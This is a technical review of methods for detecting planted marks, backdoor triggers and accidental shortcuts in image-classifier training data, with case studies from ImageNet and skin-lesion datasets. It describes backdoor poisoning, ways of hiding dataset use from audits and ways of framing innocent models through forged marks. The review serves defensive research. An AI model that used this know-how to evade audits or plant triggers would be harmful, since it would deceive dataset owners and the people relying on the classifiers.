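If a detector flags a model and also identifies the marked class, the model's owner knows which images to check. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) tried to do both in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, using time series, such as accelerometer readings from a walking robot, rather than images. In each of 40 two-class datasets, they added a spike at the first time point of every training example in one class and left the test data clean. They tested their detector on the 24 datasets where the spike clearly affected a ResNet-18.

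The detector needs the model and its training data, but no clean data for comparison:

1. For each time point *t* and class *c*, average the gradient of the loss with respect to the value at *t* over all training examples in *c*. Take the absolute value, *δ*(*t*, *c*).
2. Divide the largest *δ* in the class by the sum over all time points. The score is close to 1 if a single point dominates and small if many points matter about equally.
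3. Flag the class if its score exceeds 0.15, and flag the dataset if either class does.

The method flagged 19 of the 24 altered datasets and none of the 24 original ones. It was less reliable at identifying the marked class. In four of the 19 flagged datasets, the unmarked class also exceeded the threshold, leaving 15 in which only the marked class did. This may be another case where a missing signal is evidence for the other class. Choosing the class with the higher score would have given the right answer in three of those four datasets.

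The test raised no false alarms, but one of the original datasets scored 0.146, just under the threshold of 0.15, and Ibarra and colleagues give no reason for choosing that threshold. It also isn't equally strict for series of different lengths. If all points mattered equally, a series of 24 points would score 0.042 and one of 900 points would score 0.001. Ibarra and colleagues report only one clean and one altered model per dataset, so their results don't show how much the scores vary with the starting weights.

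The same calculation could be applied to pixels, with one average gradient map for each class. It would work best for a mark in a fixed position, because averaging would spread out the gradients for a mark whose position varies between images.

### Owners' marks as a statistical test

A dataset's owner has an easier task than an auditor who suspects some unknown alteration, because the owner knows the mark and only has to check whether a model has learned it. The test compares the model's behaviour on the mark with that of models that never trained on the dataset.

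Jang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Bias*, call their version "undercover bias". They had noticed that an ordinary CIFAR-10 model classified 56 percent of generated pictures of empty sea as ships. They reasoned that a model that can classify a background without the object should also be able to classify a hidden mark without the photograph.

Their first marks were faint patches of noise in a different place for each class. A model trained without random flips classified 62 percent of these marks correctly, but this fell to 20 percent with horizontal flips and to 9 percent with vertical flips as well. They therefore switched to marks that survive flipping:

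1. Pair each CIFAR-10 class with a class from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Airplanes might go with pullovers.
2. Train a network to hide a clothing picture in each photograph so that the change is barely visible. Alter half of the training images this way and keep their labels.
3. Recover a mark by subtracting the original photograph from the altered one, and add the average image of the dataset to bring the brightness into the normal range.
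4. Show many such marks to the suspect model and count how often it chooses the paired class. Average this accuracy over the classes.

With *K* hidden classes, an uninvolved model should score about 1/*K*. Averaging over classes keeps the score at 1/*K* even for a model that always answers "airplane" on a test with mostly airplane marks. Jang and colleagues set the threshold at 2/*K*, or 20 percent for CIFAR-10. They reasoned that if the scores of uninvolved models form a symmetric bell curve around 1/*K* and almost never reach zero, they should almost never reach 2/*K* either.

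A pretrained EfficientNet scored an average of 54.2 percent after training on marked CIFAR-10 images and 9.9 percent after training on clean ones. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, at 96.3 and 96.4 percent. The method also worked on ImageNet, where the 1,000 classes shared ten hidden classes. Models trained on marked images scored 44.0 percent, and those trained on clean images scored 11.9 percent.

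Jang and colleagues tested the threshold with more than 300 training runs in each of several settings. No clean model reached it, and every model trained on marked images exceeded it. From the bell curve, they estimate that a clean model would reach the threshold less than 0.00003 percent of the time. This estimate assumes that the curve holds far beyond any score they observed. Without that assumption, 300 clean runs with no false alarms show only that the false alarm rate is probably below 1 percent.

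Repeating the training matters more than showing each model more marks, for the same reason as with the classifiers trained on shuffled labels. If a clean model happened to classify hidden pullovers as airplanes, testing it on thousands more pullovers would only confirm that it does so.

### Hiding the evidence or faking it

Someone who has copied a dataset may try to defeat the owner's test. *DATABench* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for nine methods for testing whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. The paper calls this task "dataset auditing", although the auditor examines a model rather than the images. Some methods look for traces of the original data, such as unusually confident answers on training images, and others rely on added marks.

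The researchers tried 17 ways of hiding that a model had used a dataset, including processing the data to remove marks, training the model to reveal less about its training images, and blocking inputs that look like part of an audit. They also tried five ways of falsely implicating a model that had never used the dataset. None of the nine auditing methods was robust or reliable enough at distinguishing models that had used the dataset from those that hadn't, and even simple attacks could considerably weaken their performance.

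An accuser can frame an innocent model by choosing the mark after seeing the model. The accuser makes tiny changes to images until the model gives the desired answers, then presents those images as the marked data. Testing the original marks on models trained on clean data does not measure how often this would succeed. Depositing the marks with a third party before the suspect model exists would make such a forgery harder.

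Shao and colleagues' results matter most in disputes over copying, where one side benefits from a wrong answer. Someone checking their own model for an accidental timestamp usually has no opponent who wants the test to fail, but also has no record of which mark to test for.

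## Tests of audits that examine the dataset itself

Anyone who has the training images can search them for a planted signal without examining a task model. The simplest audits compute statistics of the pixel values. Others test attributes recorded for each image, or use a network to pick out images that look altered.

### Pixel values that do not vary

When researchers set the blue value of the same pixel to 0 in every CIFAR-10 training image of an airplane, that value's standard deviation within the class is 0. In unaltered photographs it would be perhaps 60, on a scale from 0 to 255. Most people would overlook the change, but an auditor can find it within seconds by computing the standard deviation of all 3,072 values in each of the ten classes.

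The other nine classes are useful as negative controls, because a constant value is not always suspicious. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a black background, the corner pixels are black in almost every image of every digit, so they don't help predict the label. An auditor should look for values that are constant in one class and vary in the others.

At lower doses, an audit that looks for low variance can miss the signal. Suppose the blue value normally has a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 60, so its variance is 3,600. If it is set to 0 in half the airplane images, the variance rises to about 6,000. Counting how often each exact value occurs would still reveal the signal, since half the images would have the same value.

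Faint noise that is the same for every image of a class is harder to find. Adding 8 to a value in every image raises its mean by 8 and leaves its variance almost unchanged, so the auditor has to know what the mean should be, and can estimate it from the clean test images. With 5,000 training and 1,000 test airplanes, the standard error of the difference between the two means is 60 × √(1/5,000 + 1/1,000), or about 2.1, so a shift of 8 is nearly four standard errors. One such difference among 3,072 values could be chance, but noise over the whole image would shift thousands of them.

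A watermark whose position varies would escape these checks, because no single pixel has the same value often enough. JPEG compression could also hide a fixed pixel from a search for exact values.

### Telling training images from clean ones

A classifier can compare the training and test images without the auditor having to choose a statistic. Lopez-Paz and Oquab analyse this approach in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016). Applied to one class of an image dataset, it works as follows:

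1. Take equal numbers of training images and clean test images, and label each image by the set it came from.
2. Shuffle them and hold some back.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to tell the two sets apart.
4. Measure its accuracy on the images held back. If the sets do not differ, it should be about 50 percent.

If the auditor holds back *n* images, chance accuracy has a standard error of 1/(2√*n*). CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test airplanes, so an auditor could combine them with 1,000 training airplanes and hold back half. The standard error would be 1.6 percentage points, and accuracy above 52.6 percent would be significant at the usual 5 percent level. If every training airplane has the altered pixel, a classifier that finds the pixel will be right every time.

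At a dose *d*, the best possible accuracy is (1 + *d*)/2, because nothing distinguishes the unmarked training airplanes from the test airplanes. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, the probability of detecting the difference in this example is 94 percent at a dose of 10 percent, 47 percent at 5 percent, and 16 percent at 2 percent. These figures are optimistic because they assume the classifier learns to recognise the signal perfectly. At a dose of 5 percent, the classifier would have only about 25 marked images to learn from.

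Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments included both kinds of control, though they did not test planted signals. On photographs of faces, their neural network classifier detected the difference between positive and negative expressions in 99.7 percent of trials. When both sets contained the same mixture of expressions, it raised a false alarm in 0.2 percent of trials. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also point out that the classifier's most confident answers show which examples differ, so an auditor could inspect those images first.

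The test can raise an alarm even if no one altered the images, because the two sets may come from different cameras or years. Running the same test on every class helps distinguish these cases, because a difference in cameras or years would probably affect more than one class.

The test needs clean images for comparison. Validation images split off after the alteration are not clean, and neither are test images with the same accidental watermark. The auditor could collect airplane images from another source, but a classifier could then recognise the source by its cameras, cropping or compression, and might flag every class.

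### Testing recorded attributes

Many datasets include a table of image attributes, such as the hospital, the camera or the presence of a ruler. An auditor can use this table to look for shortcuts without clean reference images. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) measures each attribute's utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and its detectability, which is how well a network can read the attribute from the image.

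Both measures use entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity in bits. If its possible values have probabilities *pᵢ*, its entropy is *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

This is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and computing it requires only the table.

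For detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the image. They divide the dataset into three parts and predict each part with a network trained on the other two, so that every image gets a prediction *Â* from a network that has not seen it. They then compute the conditional mutual information:

CMI(*Â*; *A* | *Y*) = *H*(*Â* | *Y*) − *H*(*Â* | *A*, *Y*)

The mutual information is conditioned on *Y* because a network could predict the attribute from the diagnosis alone. If most malignant moles in a dataset were photographed with a ruler, a network that recognised malignancy could predict "ruler" without detecting one. Conditional mutual information measures whether the predictions distinguish images with a ruler from images without one among moles with the same diagnosis.

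Estimates from a finite dataset are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers add a permutation test. They exchange attribute values between similar cases, which preserves the link between attribute and label but breaks any other link between attribute and prediction. They repeat this 1,000 times. The attribute counts as detectable if the estimate from the original data is higher than 95 percent of the estimates from the shuffled data.

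An attribute that has utility and is detectable is a potential shortcut. Someone with medical knowledge must then decide whether it is a legitimate clue, as a patient's age might be.

### Compression, noise and an artifact that did not exist

Pavlak and colleagues tested the method on HAM10000, a collection of skin photographs, using 7,387 images after removing repeated pictures of the same lesion. The task was to recognise malignant lesions. ResNet-18 networks predicted the attributes, and the task model was a Swin Transformer, a different type of network.

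They first checked that utility matters to a task model. They compressed 1,000 images heavily enough for the compression to be visible and made it increasingly common among malignant lesions. In a worst-case test set, they compressed every benign image and no malignant one. The task model's AUC on this set fell rapidly as utility rose and ended below 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

The negative control used a made-up artifact. The images were left unchanged, and each was given a random "artifact" label that was correlated with malignancy to a varying degree. When the correlation was reasonably strong, the attribute networks predicted these labels well above chance, so an audit based only on their accuracy would have reported a visible artifact. Conditional mutual information avoided this false alarm, as all its confidence intervals included zero.

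They then added noise unrelated to the diagnosis, at decreasing strengths, to check whether conditioning on the label made the method miss real signals. The table gives the AUC of the attribute network, the rescaled conditional mutual information, and its percentile among the shuffled values.

| Standard deviation of noise | AUC | Detectability | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.997 to 1.0 | 100 |
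| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.050 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.53 | about 0 | 9 |
| 0 | 0.52 | about 0 | 60 |

The permutation test still detected noise of 0.01, which the attribute network recognised only some of the time. The test failed to detect noise of 0.001, but the network performed close to chance at that level.

The largest experiment covered 36 combinations of artifact and correlation with malignancy, and the permutation test detected 32 of them. The four misses all involved very light compression, which lowered the task model's AUC by 0.0003 on average, well within the margin of error. Artifacts with higher utility did more damage to the task model. Among those with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more damage, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80.

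These are good results for a method that never examines the task model, but an auditor who tests a long list at a 95 percent threshold should expect a few false alarms.

### A signal on every image of a class

Signals planted in a single class expose a weakness that these experiments did not examine. Suppose a dataset has ten classes of equal size, and a share *d* of one class has the signal while no other image does. Let *h*(*p*) be the entropy of a yes-or-no attribute with probability *p*. The signal's utility is then

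*h*(*d*/10) − *h*(*d*)/10.

This is *h*(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits at full dose, since *h*(1) is zero, and 0.286 − 0.100 ≈ 0.19 bits at a dose of 50 percent.

Detectability behaves differently. The predictions can't reveal more about the attribute than there is left to learn once the label is known, so

CMI(*Â*; *A* | *Y*) ≤ *H*(*A* | *Y*).

If every airplane has the signal and no other image does, the label determines the attribute. *H*(*A* | *Y*) and detectability are then both zero, even if the signal is a bright red square covering half the picture. The permutation test can't reveal the signal either, because swapping attribute values among airplanes changes nothing when the values are all the same.

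| Dose | Utility (bits) | Highest possible detectability (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.469 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.390 | 0.047 |
| 50% | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 0.034 | 0.047 |
| 2% | 0.007 | 0.014 |

Pavlak and colleagues noticed that detectability fell as utility rose, and concluded that the two are not independent. The limit above probably explains why. The entropy of an attribute is the sum of its utility and *H*(*A* | *Y*), so if the number of marked images is fixed, each extra bit of utility lowers the highest possible detectability by one bit. Their published values are rescaled, so they would not follow this rule exactly.

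The zero reflects a real ambiguity in the data. A network that predicts "marked" for every airplane may be detecting the signal or only the airplane. An auditor who can edit the images could find out which by removing the signal from some airplanes or adding it to some frogs. If the images can't be edited, it would be sensible to investigate any attribute with very high utility, whatever its detectability. *Data AUDIT* requires both utility and detectability to flag an attribute, so it would not flag a signal planted at full dose, which is the usual dose in experiments on a single class.

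Like a concept score, the method can test only attributes that somebody has listed. Nobody records whether the blue value of one pixel is 0, and a hospital tag appears in the table only if someone has already noticed it.

### What G-AUDIT changes

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), by most of the same researchers, describes G-AUDIT, which extends the method to text and tables of patient data. *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the study, according to *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*.

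For images, G-AUDIT instead controls for the label by training a separate attribute network for each label. One network is trained only on malignant lesions and another only on benign ones, so neither can use the difference between malignant and benign to predict the attribute. The method then pools the predictions and computes the ordinary mutual information MI(*A*; *Â*).

At full dose, this makes the audit certain to flag the mark instead of certain to miss it. The airplane network trains only on marked images, so it learns to predict "marked" every time, and the other networks learn to predict "unmarked". The pooled predictions match the attribute perfectly, and detectability reaches its maximum of 0.469 bits. An invented artifact with the same labels would get the same score, because the networks can predict the labels without using the images.

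The problem remains at slightly lower doses. Suppose an invisible signal is listed for 90 percent of airplanes and no other images. A network that can't detect the signal would be most accurate if it predicted "marked" for every airplane and for no other image. The pooled predictions would then contain 0.390 of a possible 0.436 bits of information about the attribute, all of it from the label.

This leak is limited, however, because MI(*A*; *Â*) can't exceed the attribute's utility if the images reveal nothing about the attribute beyond what the label does. Detectability well above utility is therefore good evidence that the attribute is visible. In the skin photographs of ISIC 2019, the height of the original image had a detectability of 0.887 and a utility of 0.050, so the leak can't account for that result.

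G-AUDIT includes a planted signal to help interpret utility values as small as 0.050. The researchers insert an easily visible artifact, such as a watermark in a fixed position, and vary its utility by changing how often it matches the label. They train a task model at each level and test it on images where the watermark indicates the wrong class. For ISIC 2019, an artifact with about the same utility as image height could lower the AUC by about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, because real attributes may be harder to detect.

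Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure, G-AUDIT, would automatically reveal problems such as digital watermarks in X-rays, which earlier researchers found by inspecting the images. However, G-AUDIT can reveal a watermark only if the table has a column for it.

Requiring several tests to agree can reduce false alarms about the listed attributes. *ShortKit-ML* combines methods that look for shortcuts in embeddings, the lists of numbers a pretrained network uses to represent images. On artificial data with no effect, three of its 12 benchmarked methods raised an alarm, but requiring at least seven to agree eliminated the false alarms. This rule can easily miss small effects, since only five methods detected the smallest one tested.

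### Screens for individual altered images

Many methods from backdoor research try to find the altered images without a list of attributes. Two early ones, from 2018, train a classifier on the suspect data and examine how its later layers represent the images of each class.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, divide each class into two clusters with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar points. K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the method needs a further check of whether the division is meaningful, such as measuring how clearly the clusters are separated. If the separation is clear, the method treats the smaller cluster as altered, assuming that an attacker can't alter more than half of a class.

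Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each image instead:

1. Subtract the class average from the network's representation *r*(*x*) of each image.
2. Find the direction *v* in which the results vary most.
3. Give each image the score ((*r*(*x*) − average) · *v*)², and remove the images with the highest scores.

"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" describes a method that looks for altered images by finding outliers in a trained network's representation of each class. In tests on CIFAR-10, where the alterations were single pixels and small shapes, the method removed all the altered images in many cases. The same calculation failed on the raw pixels because ordinary differences between photographs hid the signal, which the network's representation amplified. Counting exact values at each position might have worked on the raw pixels, since hundreds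 of the altered images shared one colour at the same place.

These methods depend on a contrast between marked and unmarked images within a class, so they are badly suited to a signal at full dose, when every airplane is marked. At a dose of 80 percent, the clean images would be the smaller group, and removing them would leave the network with only marked airplanes.

The images in those tests also had wrong labels, so they differed from the rest of the class in more than the mark. Chen and colleagues use the wrong labels in another check. They retrain the network without a suspicious cluster, then use the new network to classify the removed images. If most of the images get the label they had in the dataset, they consider the cluster legitimate. Airplanes with an altered pixel would probably pass this check because they are correctly labeled.

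Later work confirmed that clustering handles subtle signals poorly and raises false alarms. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering separates the images poorly when the signal is a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied clustering to backdoors that models had learned from ordinary data. It could not distinguish sets that contained such backdoors from clean sets, many of which looked more suspicious.

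Another approach is to train a model to recognize clean images of a class. Smutny (2025) tested this on MNIST with discriminators from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Smutny trained one discriminator for each digit on 1,000 clean images, then tested it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 altered images of the same digit. The discriminators detected every altered image once the alteration strength reached 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the digit.

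This result is less impressive than it sounds because Smutny had the discriminator flag any image that scored below the average for clean images. If clean scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of all clean images will be flagged. Smutny considers false alarms a minor problem because a person can review the flagged images, but reviewing half a dataset is a lot of work. The discriminators also did not reliably recognise their own digit. The one for 4 gave higher scores to images of 1 and 9 than to images of 4. Smutny recommends them only as a first check alongside other methods.

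### Screening with a few clean images

A method from November 2026 needs far fewer clean examples. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use 30 clean reference images per class:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data and record its internal representation of every image.
2. For each suspect image, find the weighted average of the clean references from its class that comes closest to its representation. Subtract this average, which leaves the part that the clean images can't explain.
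3. In each class, estimate whether a group of these remainders is shifted in a common direction.
4. Flag a class only if its shift is much stronger than is typical of the other classes.
5. In a flagged class, remove the images that lie unusually far in that direction compared with the clean references.

The researchers compared SCR with eight other methods on 12 kinds of backdoor and three datasets. SCR found at least 98 percent of the altered images in every case. On every dataset, each of the other methods found less than 80 percent in at least one case. Four of the backdoors kept the true labels, as a planted signal does. On CIFAR-10, SCR found 99.96 to 100 percent of the images altered with these four backdoors at doses of 10 and 50 percent.

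SCR also passed a negative control, flagging no class in the three unaltered datasets and so removing nothing. This result depended on step 4, without which SCR wrongly removed 47 to 63 percent of clean images in the altered datasets.

SCR's average false alarm rate was below 2 percent on each dataset, but the errors were concentrated in the flagged class. In one CIFAR-10 example, the researchers altered 500 images of a single class. SCR flagged only that class and found all 500, with a false alarm rate of 2.44 percent. Because the dataset had 49,500 clean images, SCR also removed about 1,200 of them, more than a quarter of the clean images in that class. About 70 percent of the flagged images were therefore unaltered.

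Yang and colleagues did not test a dose of 100 percent. SCR might still work at that dose, because it compares each image with clean references and does not need unmarked images in the suspect class. It would probably fail if every class had its own signal, as in the one-pixel experiment on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, because no class would stand out. *RPP* (2026) criticises existing defences for also assuming that all classes have about the same number of images, though such balance is rare in practice.

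### Why every screen needs an assumption

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no method can find planted signals without some assumption about the data or the signal. Most screens treat altered images as outliers, but a planted signal may be just another feature of the images, and real datasets contain many unusual features.

They support this with two examples from ImageNet. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other images containing a hat as cats. Some real cats wear hats, so the altered images were at least somewhat plausible, and it is unclear on what grounds a screen should reject them.

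The second example used unaltered training data. Adding a tennis ball to a test image was enough to make an ordinary model predict "tennis ball". Earlier research had found that antlers have the same effect for the deer class in CIFAR-10. By most definitions these features are backdoors, although nobody planted them. A screen that uses only images and labels cannot distinguish them from features that somebody added on purpose.

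Detection is still possible under this argument, but each method works only where its assumption holds. Clustering assumes that a network represents altered and clean images differently. Other screens assume that the mark is small, or that altered images do not help the model classify clean ones. The variance scan assumes that natural photographs do not share an identical value at the same position. This is safe for most photographs but could fail for a class of products always photographed on a white background.

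Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the planted signal is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on images with the feature when *k* training images contain it, where a higher output means a more confident correct answer. The feature's strength is

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

the gain from one more such training image. An effective backdoor has to be strong at some point, because the output is low when no training image has the trigger and high when all the altered images are included. If another feature with equally many examples were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and a screen would have no reason to prefer the planted one.

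The researchers trained 100,000 networks for each of eight altered versions of CIFAR-10, usually on random halves of the data, to estimate a feature's strength without knowing the feature. They used these networks to estimate how much each training image affects the prediction for every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly support one another's predictions, and scored each image by how often it appeared in such a group.

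Removing the highest-scoring 10 or 20 percent of images and retraining raised accuracy on marked test images from between 11 and 76 percent to between 83 and 85 percent across all eight cases. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Activation clustering, tested for comparison, never improved accuracy on marked images by more than about nine points.

The assumption failed in one of the eight cases because so many images carried the trigger that networks could learn it fully from half the dataset. Adding one more example then made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30 percent solved the problem, but the researchers recognised the problem only because they knew which images they had altered. A signal on every image of a class could cause the same problem.

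The method also removes a fixed share of the images, even from an unaltered dataset. In that case, it would remove images that share some strong natural feature, without showing whether that feature is a shortcut or really belongs to the class, as the ball does in images labeled "tennis ball".

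## Class-specific signals that were in published datasets by accident

Some published image datasets contain class-specific signals that nobody planted as a test. In several cases, researchers have removed the signal or added it to other images to see whether classifiers depend on it. These cases help researchers judge how closely planted signals resemble real faults.

### Watermarks on cartons and frames around mountain bikes

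Many of ImageNet's carton photographs have a watermark and a web address, and a few of its mountain bike photographs have a grey frame. The watermark is on 43.8 percent of the carton training images, while the frame is on only 2.8 percent of the mountain bike images, or roughly 35 photographs. Researchers found both signals using explanations of trained networks. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) later chose them for further study in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* because they reliably mislead popular pretrained networks.

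In their tests, a network had to choose between two similar classes, such as cartons and crates or mountain bikes and tandems. They pasted the signal onto every test image of both classes and compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on the originals. The signal lowered accuracy in every task, though the grey frame had only a small effect. Linhardt and colleagues point out that this is not the worst case, because a watermark that makes a crate look like a carton also makes real cartons easier to recognise, which offsets some of the errors.

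### A search through all of ImageNet

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for features that can trigger a prediction on their own. A bird feeder, for example, can make a network answer "hummingbird" when there is no bird in the picture. Their method has four steps:

1. For every training image of a class, take the 2,048 activations in the network's second-to-last layer and multiply each by its weight for that class. Apart from a constant, the products add up to the class score.
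2. Find the directions in which these products vary most within the class, called principal components. Each component contributes a part of the class score and often corresponds to a subgroup of images, such as those with a bird feeder.
3. For each of the 128 components that vary most, start from a plain grey image and adjust its pixels to increase the component's contribution. Keep the ten components whose adjusted images the network assigns to the class most confidently.
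4. Show a person the adjusted image for each component, the five training images in which the component is strongest, and their heatmaps. The person marks the component as spurious if all of these point to something other than the class object.

Step 3 works only with a network trained to resist tiny adversarial changes, because an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise. One person reviewed all the classes in about 13 hours and marked 337 components. After a second person checked them, 322 remained in 233 classes.

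The researchers then looked for real photographs that showed the feature without the object. Four networks, three of them with ordinary training, classified bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. They also classified bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a class for bees. The researchers selected photographs on which all four networks agreed, so these examples show that the errors occur but not how often.

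To compare more networks, they collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. They scored each network by its AUC for telling real test images of the class from photographs that show only the feature, so a network that did not rely on the feature would score close to 1. The network used for the search averaged 0.630, partly because they had also used it to select the photographs. Three stronger networks trained only on the standard ImageNet classes scored between 0.803 and 0.882. Four networks first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for things like bird feeders and flags, scored between 0.893 and 0.921.

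Neuhaus and colleagues also subtracted each spurious component's positive contribution from the network's output for the class, without retraining the network or changing the images. This raised the first network's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.4 to 56.8 percent. The stronger networks' scores rose by at most 0.025, and their accuracy barely changed.

More recently, *Statistical Adversaries* (Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski, 2026) searched ImageNet for patterns strongly correlated with particular labels and used controls to discard chance correlations. The remaining patterns predictably changed the classifications made by networks with different designs. Like the earlier search, this suggests that the cause is largely the dataset rather than one network's training. The paper recommends that dataset audits treat such patterns as a security weakness as well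 as a source of bias.

### The dark row above the leopards

In *Seeing Why*, Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026) found a signal by accident. They trained classifiers designed for quantum computers and optical devices on the ten largest object classes of Caltech-101, a collection of photographs. The classifiers' class probabilities split exactly into contributions from different parts of the encoded image, so their heatmaps are calculated directly instead of estimated.

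One classifier's heatmaps showed the evidence for "leopard" along the top edge of the picture. The leopard photographs had a dark top row, with an average brightness of 50, compared with 88 in the row below and 150 for the other classes. A median of 89 percent of the net evidence for "leopard" came from a two-pixel border that makes up 23 percent of the picture.

When the researchers replaced the border with each picture's average colour, the classifier recognised only 10 percent of the leopards, and its overall accuracy fell from 62 to 47 percent. Leopards make up 30 of the 300 test pictures, so even a fall from 100 to 10 percent on them would lower overall accuracy by only nine points. At least six points of the drop must come from other classes, which means that replacing the border also reduced accuracy for reasons unrelated to the dark row. Those reasons may also explain some of the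 leopard errors.

Trimming 4 percent from every side removed the dark row. After retraining, the border supplied a median of 17 percent of the evidence for "leopard", less than its share of the area. The retraining also introduced random crops, so the trim may not be the only cause of this result.

This experiment had no clean test set. The test leopards had the dark row too, so the original accuracy of 62 percent included answers that depended on it. The researchers had also first seen the signal in heatmaps of test pictures and then measured the retrained classifiers on the same pictures, so they call their results on the trimmed pictures exploratory. They later found the same dark row in the training pictures, where the border supplied a median of 98 percent of the evidence for "leopard". If they had inspected the training pictures first, they could have found the signal without using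 the test set.

### Coloured patches beside benign moles

The ISIC collection of skin photographs includes images with large coloured patches on the skin next to the lesion. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces them to a study of moles in children, in which researchers placed the patches beside healthy moles. The patches are easy to see, but it was unclear whether classifiers use them.

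In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) trained a VGG-16 on data in which only benign images had patches. They then tested the effect of the patches by pasting them onto images without them and by removing existing ones with inpainting, which fills a region to match its surroundings. According to a summary in *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023), the classifier based its benign predictions partly on the patches, and adding patches to malignant lesions significantly increased misdiagnosis. Calling a melanoma harmless is the most dangerous error in this setting. The editorial *Special Issue on “Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis”* reports that inserting patches into all the images largely removed the shortcut.

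*Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes another removal test, on a version of ISIC in which 9,209 of 19,370 benign images have patches. With the patches removed, the classifier misclassified half the benign images, which the paper describes as random guessing. But the classifier may instead have called nearly all the images that originally had patches malignant, since they make up about half the benign images, while still recognising the others. Separate accuracies for the two groups would show which explanation is right.

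### Surgical ink

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion with a violet surgical marker. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how these markings affect a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed each of 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without ink. They also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. In the table, specificity is the share of benign moles that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged.

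| Photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| With ink, cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink raised false alarms among the 107 benign moles from 17 to 58. The AUC fell by less than 0.05, so it again did not reveal a failure that was obvious at the threshold used for diagnosis.

The researchers made this marked test set with a pen instead of image-editing software. It provides good evidence that the ink caused the errors, since the lesions were the same with and without it. The researchers suspect that the problem arose because melanomas in the training data had ink more often than benign moles did, but this is less certain because their experiment tested only the finished classifier. Cropping the marked photographs raised specificity above its level on the unmarked ones, so it did more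 than undo the effect of the ink. Cropping the unmarked photographs as well would have shown how much of the gain came from removing the ink.

### Two sources in one dataset

After testing *Data AUDIT* on planted artifacts, Pavlak and colleagues applied it to the recorded attributes of unaltered HAM10000 images. The images come from two sites, and an image's source was the attribute of greatest concern, ahead of skin tone, rulers and ink markings. They knew of no earlier report of this.

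The researchers did not test whether a melanoma classifier uses the source, so the result is only a warning. All the natural attributes also passed the detectability test, but none was a known negative control like the made-up artifact.

### How natural and planted signals differ

A natural signal is usually in the test images too, because people tend to split a dataset after collecting it. This makes the signal harder to notice from accuracy alone. Neuhaus and colleagues observe that you cannot tell from test performance that a network mistakes bird feeders for hummingbirds. The signal is easier to notice in heatmaps, though, as happened with the leopards. If the test images don't contain the signal, it is easier to notice from accuracy and harder to notice in heatmaps.

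Natural signals also tend to affect a smaller share of the class than the 100 percent that is common in planted experiments:

| Signal | Class | Share of the class's images |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | benign lesions, one version of ISIC | 48% |
| Watermark and web address | cartons | 43.8% |
| Bird feeder, clearly visible | hummingbirds | 15% |
| Ruler | malignant lesions | about 13% |
| Grey frame | mountain bikes | 2.8% |
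| Coloured patch | moles, ISIC 2019 | 1.5% |

The same coloured patches appear at both ends of the table, so the dose depends on how the dataset was assembled as well as on the signal.

Many natural signals also appear in images of other classes. The figure for rulers is a rough count from *Interpretations are useful* (2019), which also found rulers in about 5 percent of benign images. In ISIC 2019, Rane and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.18 between rulers and melanoma, and 0.22 between a red colour and benign moles. Their planted microscope lens had a correlation of 0.30 with melanoma even when it was on only 10 percent of the melanoma images, because no other class had it. Planting a signal in only a small share of a class's images is therefore not enough to make it as unreliable a clue as a natural signal.

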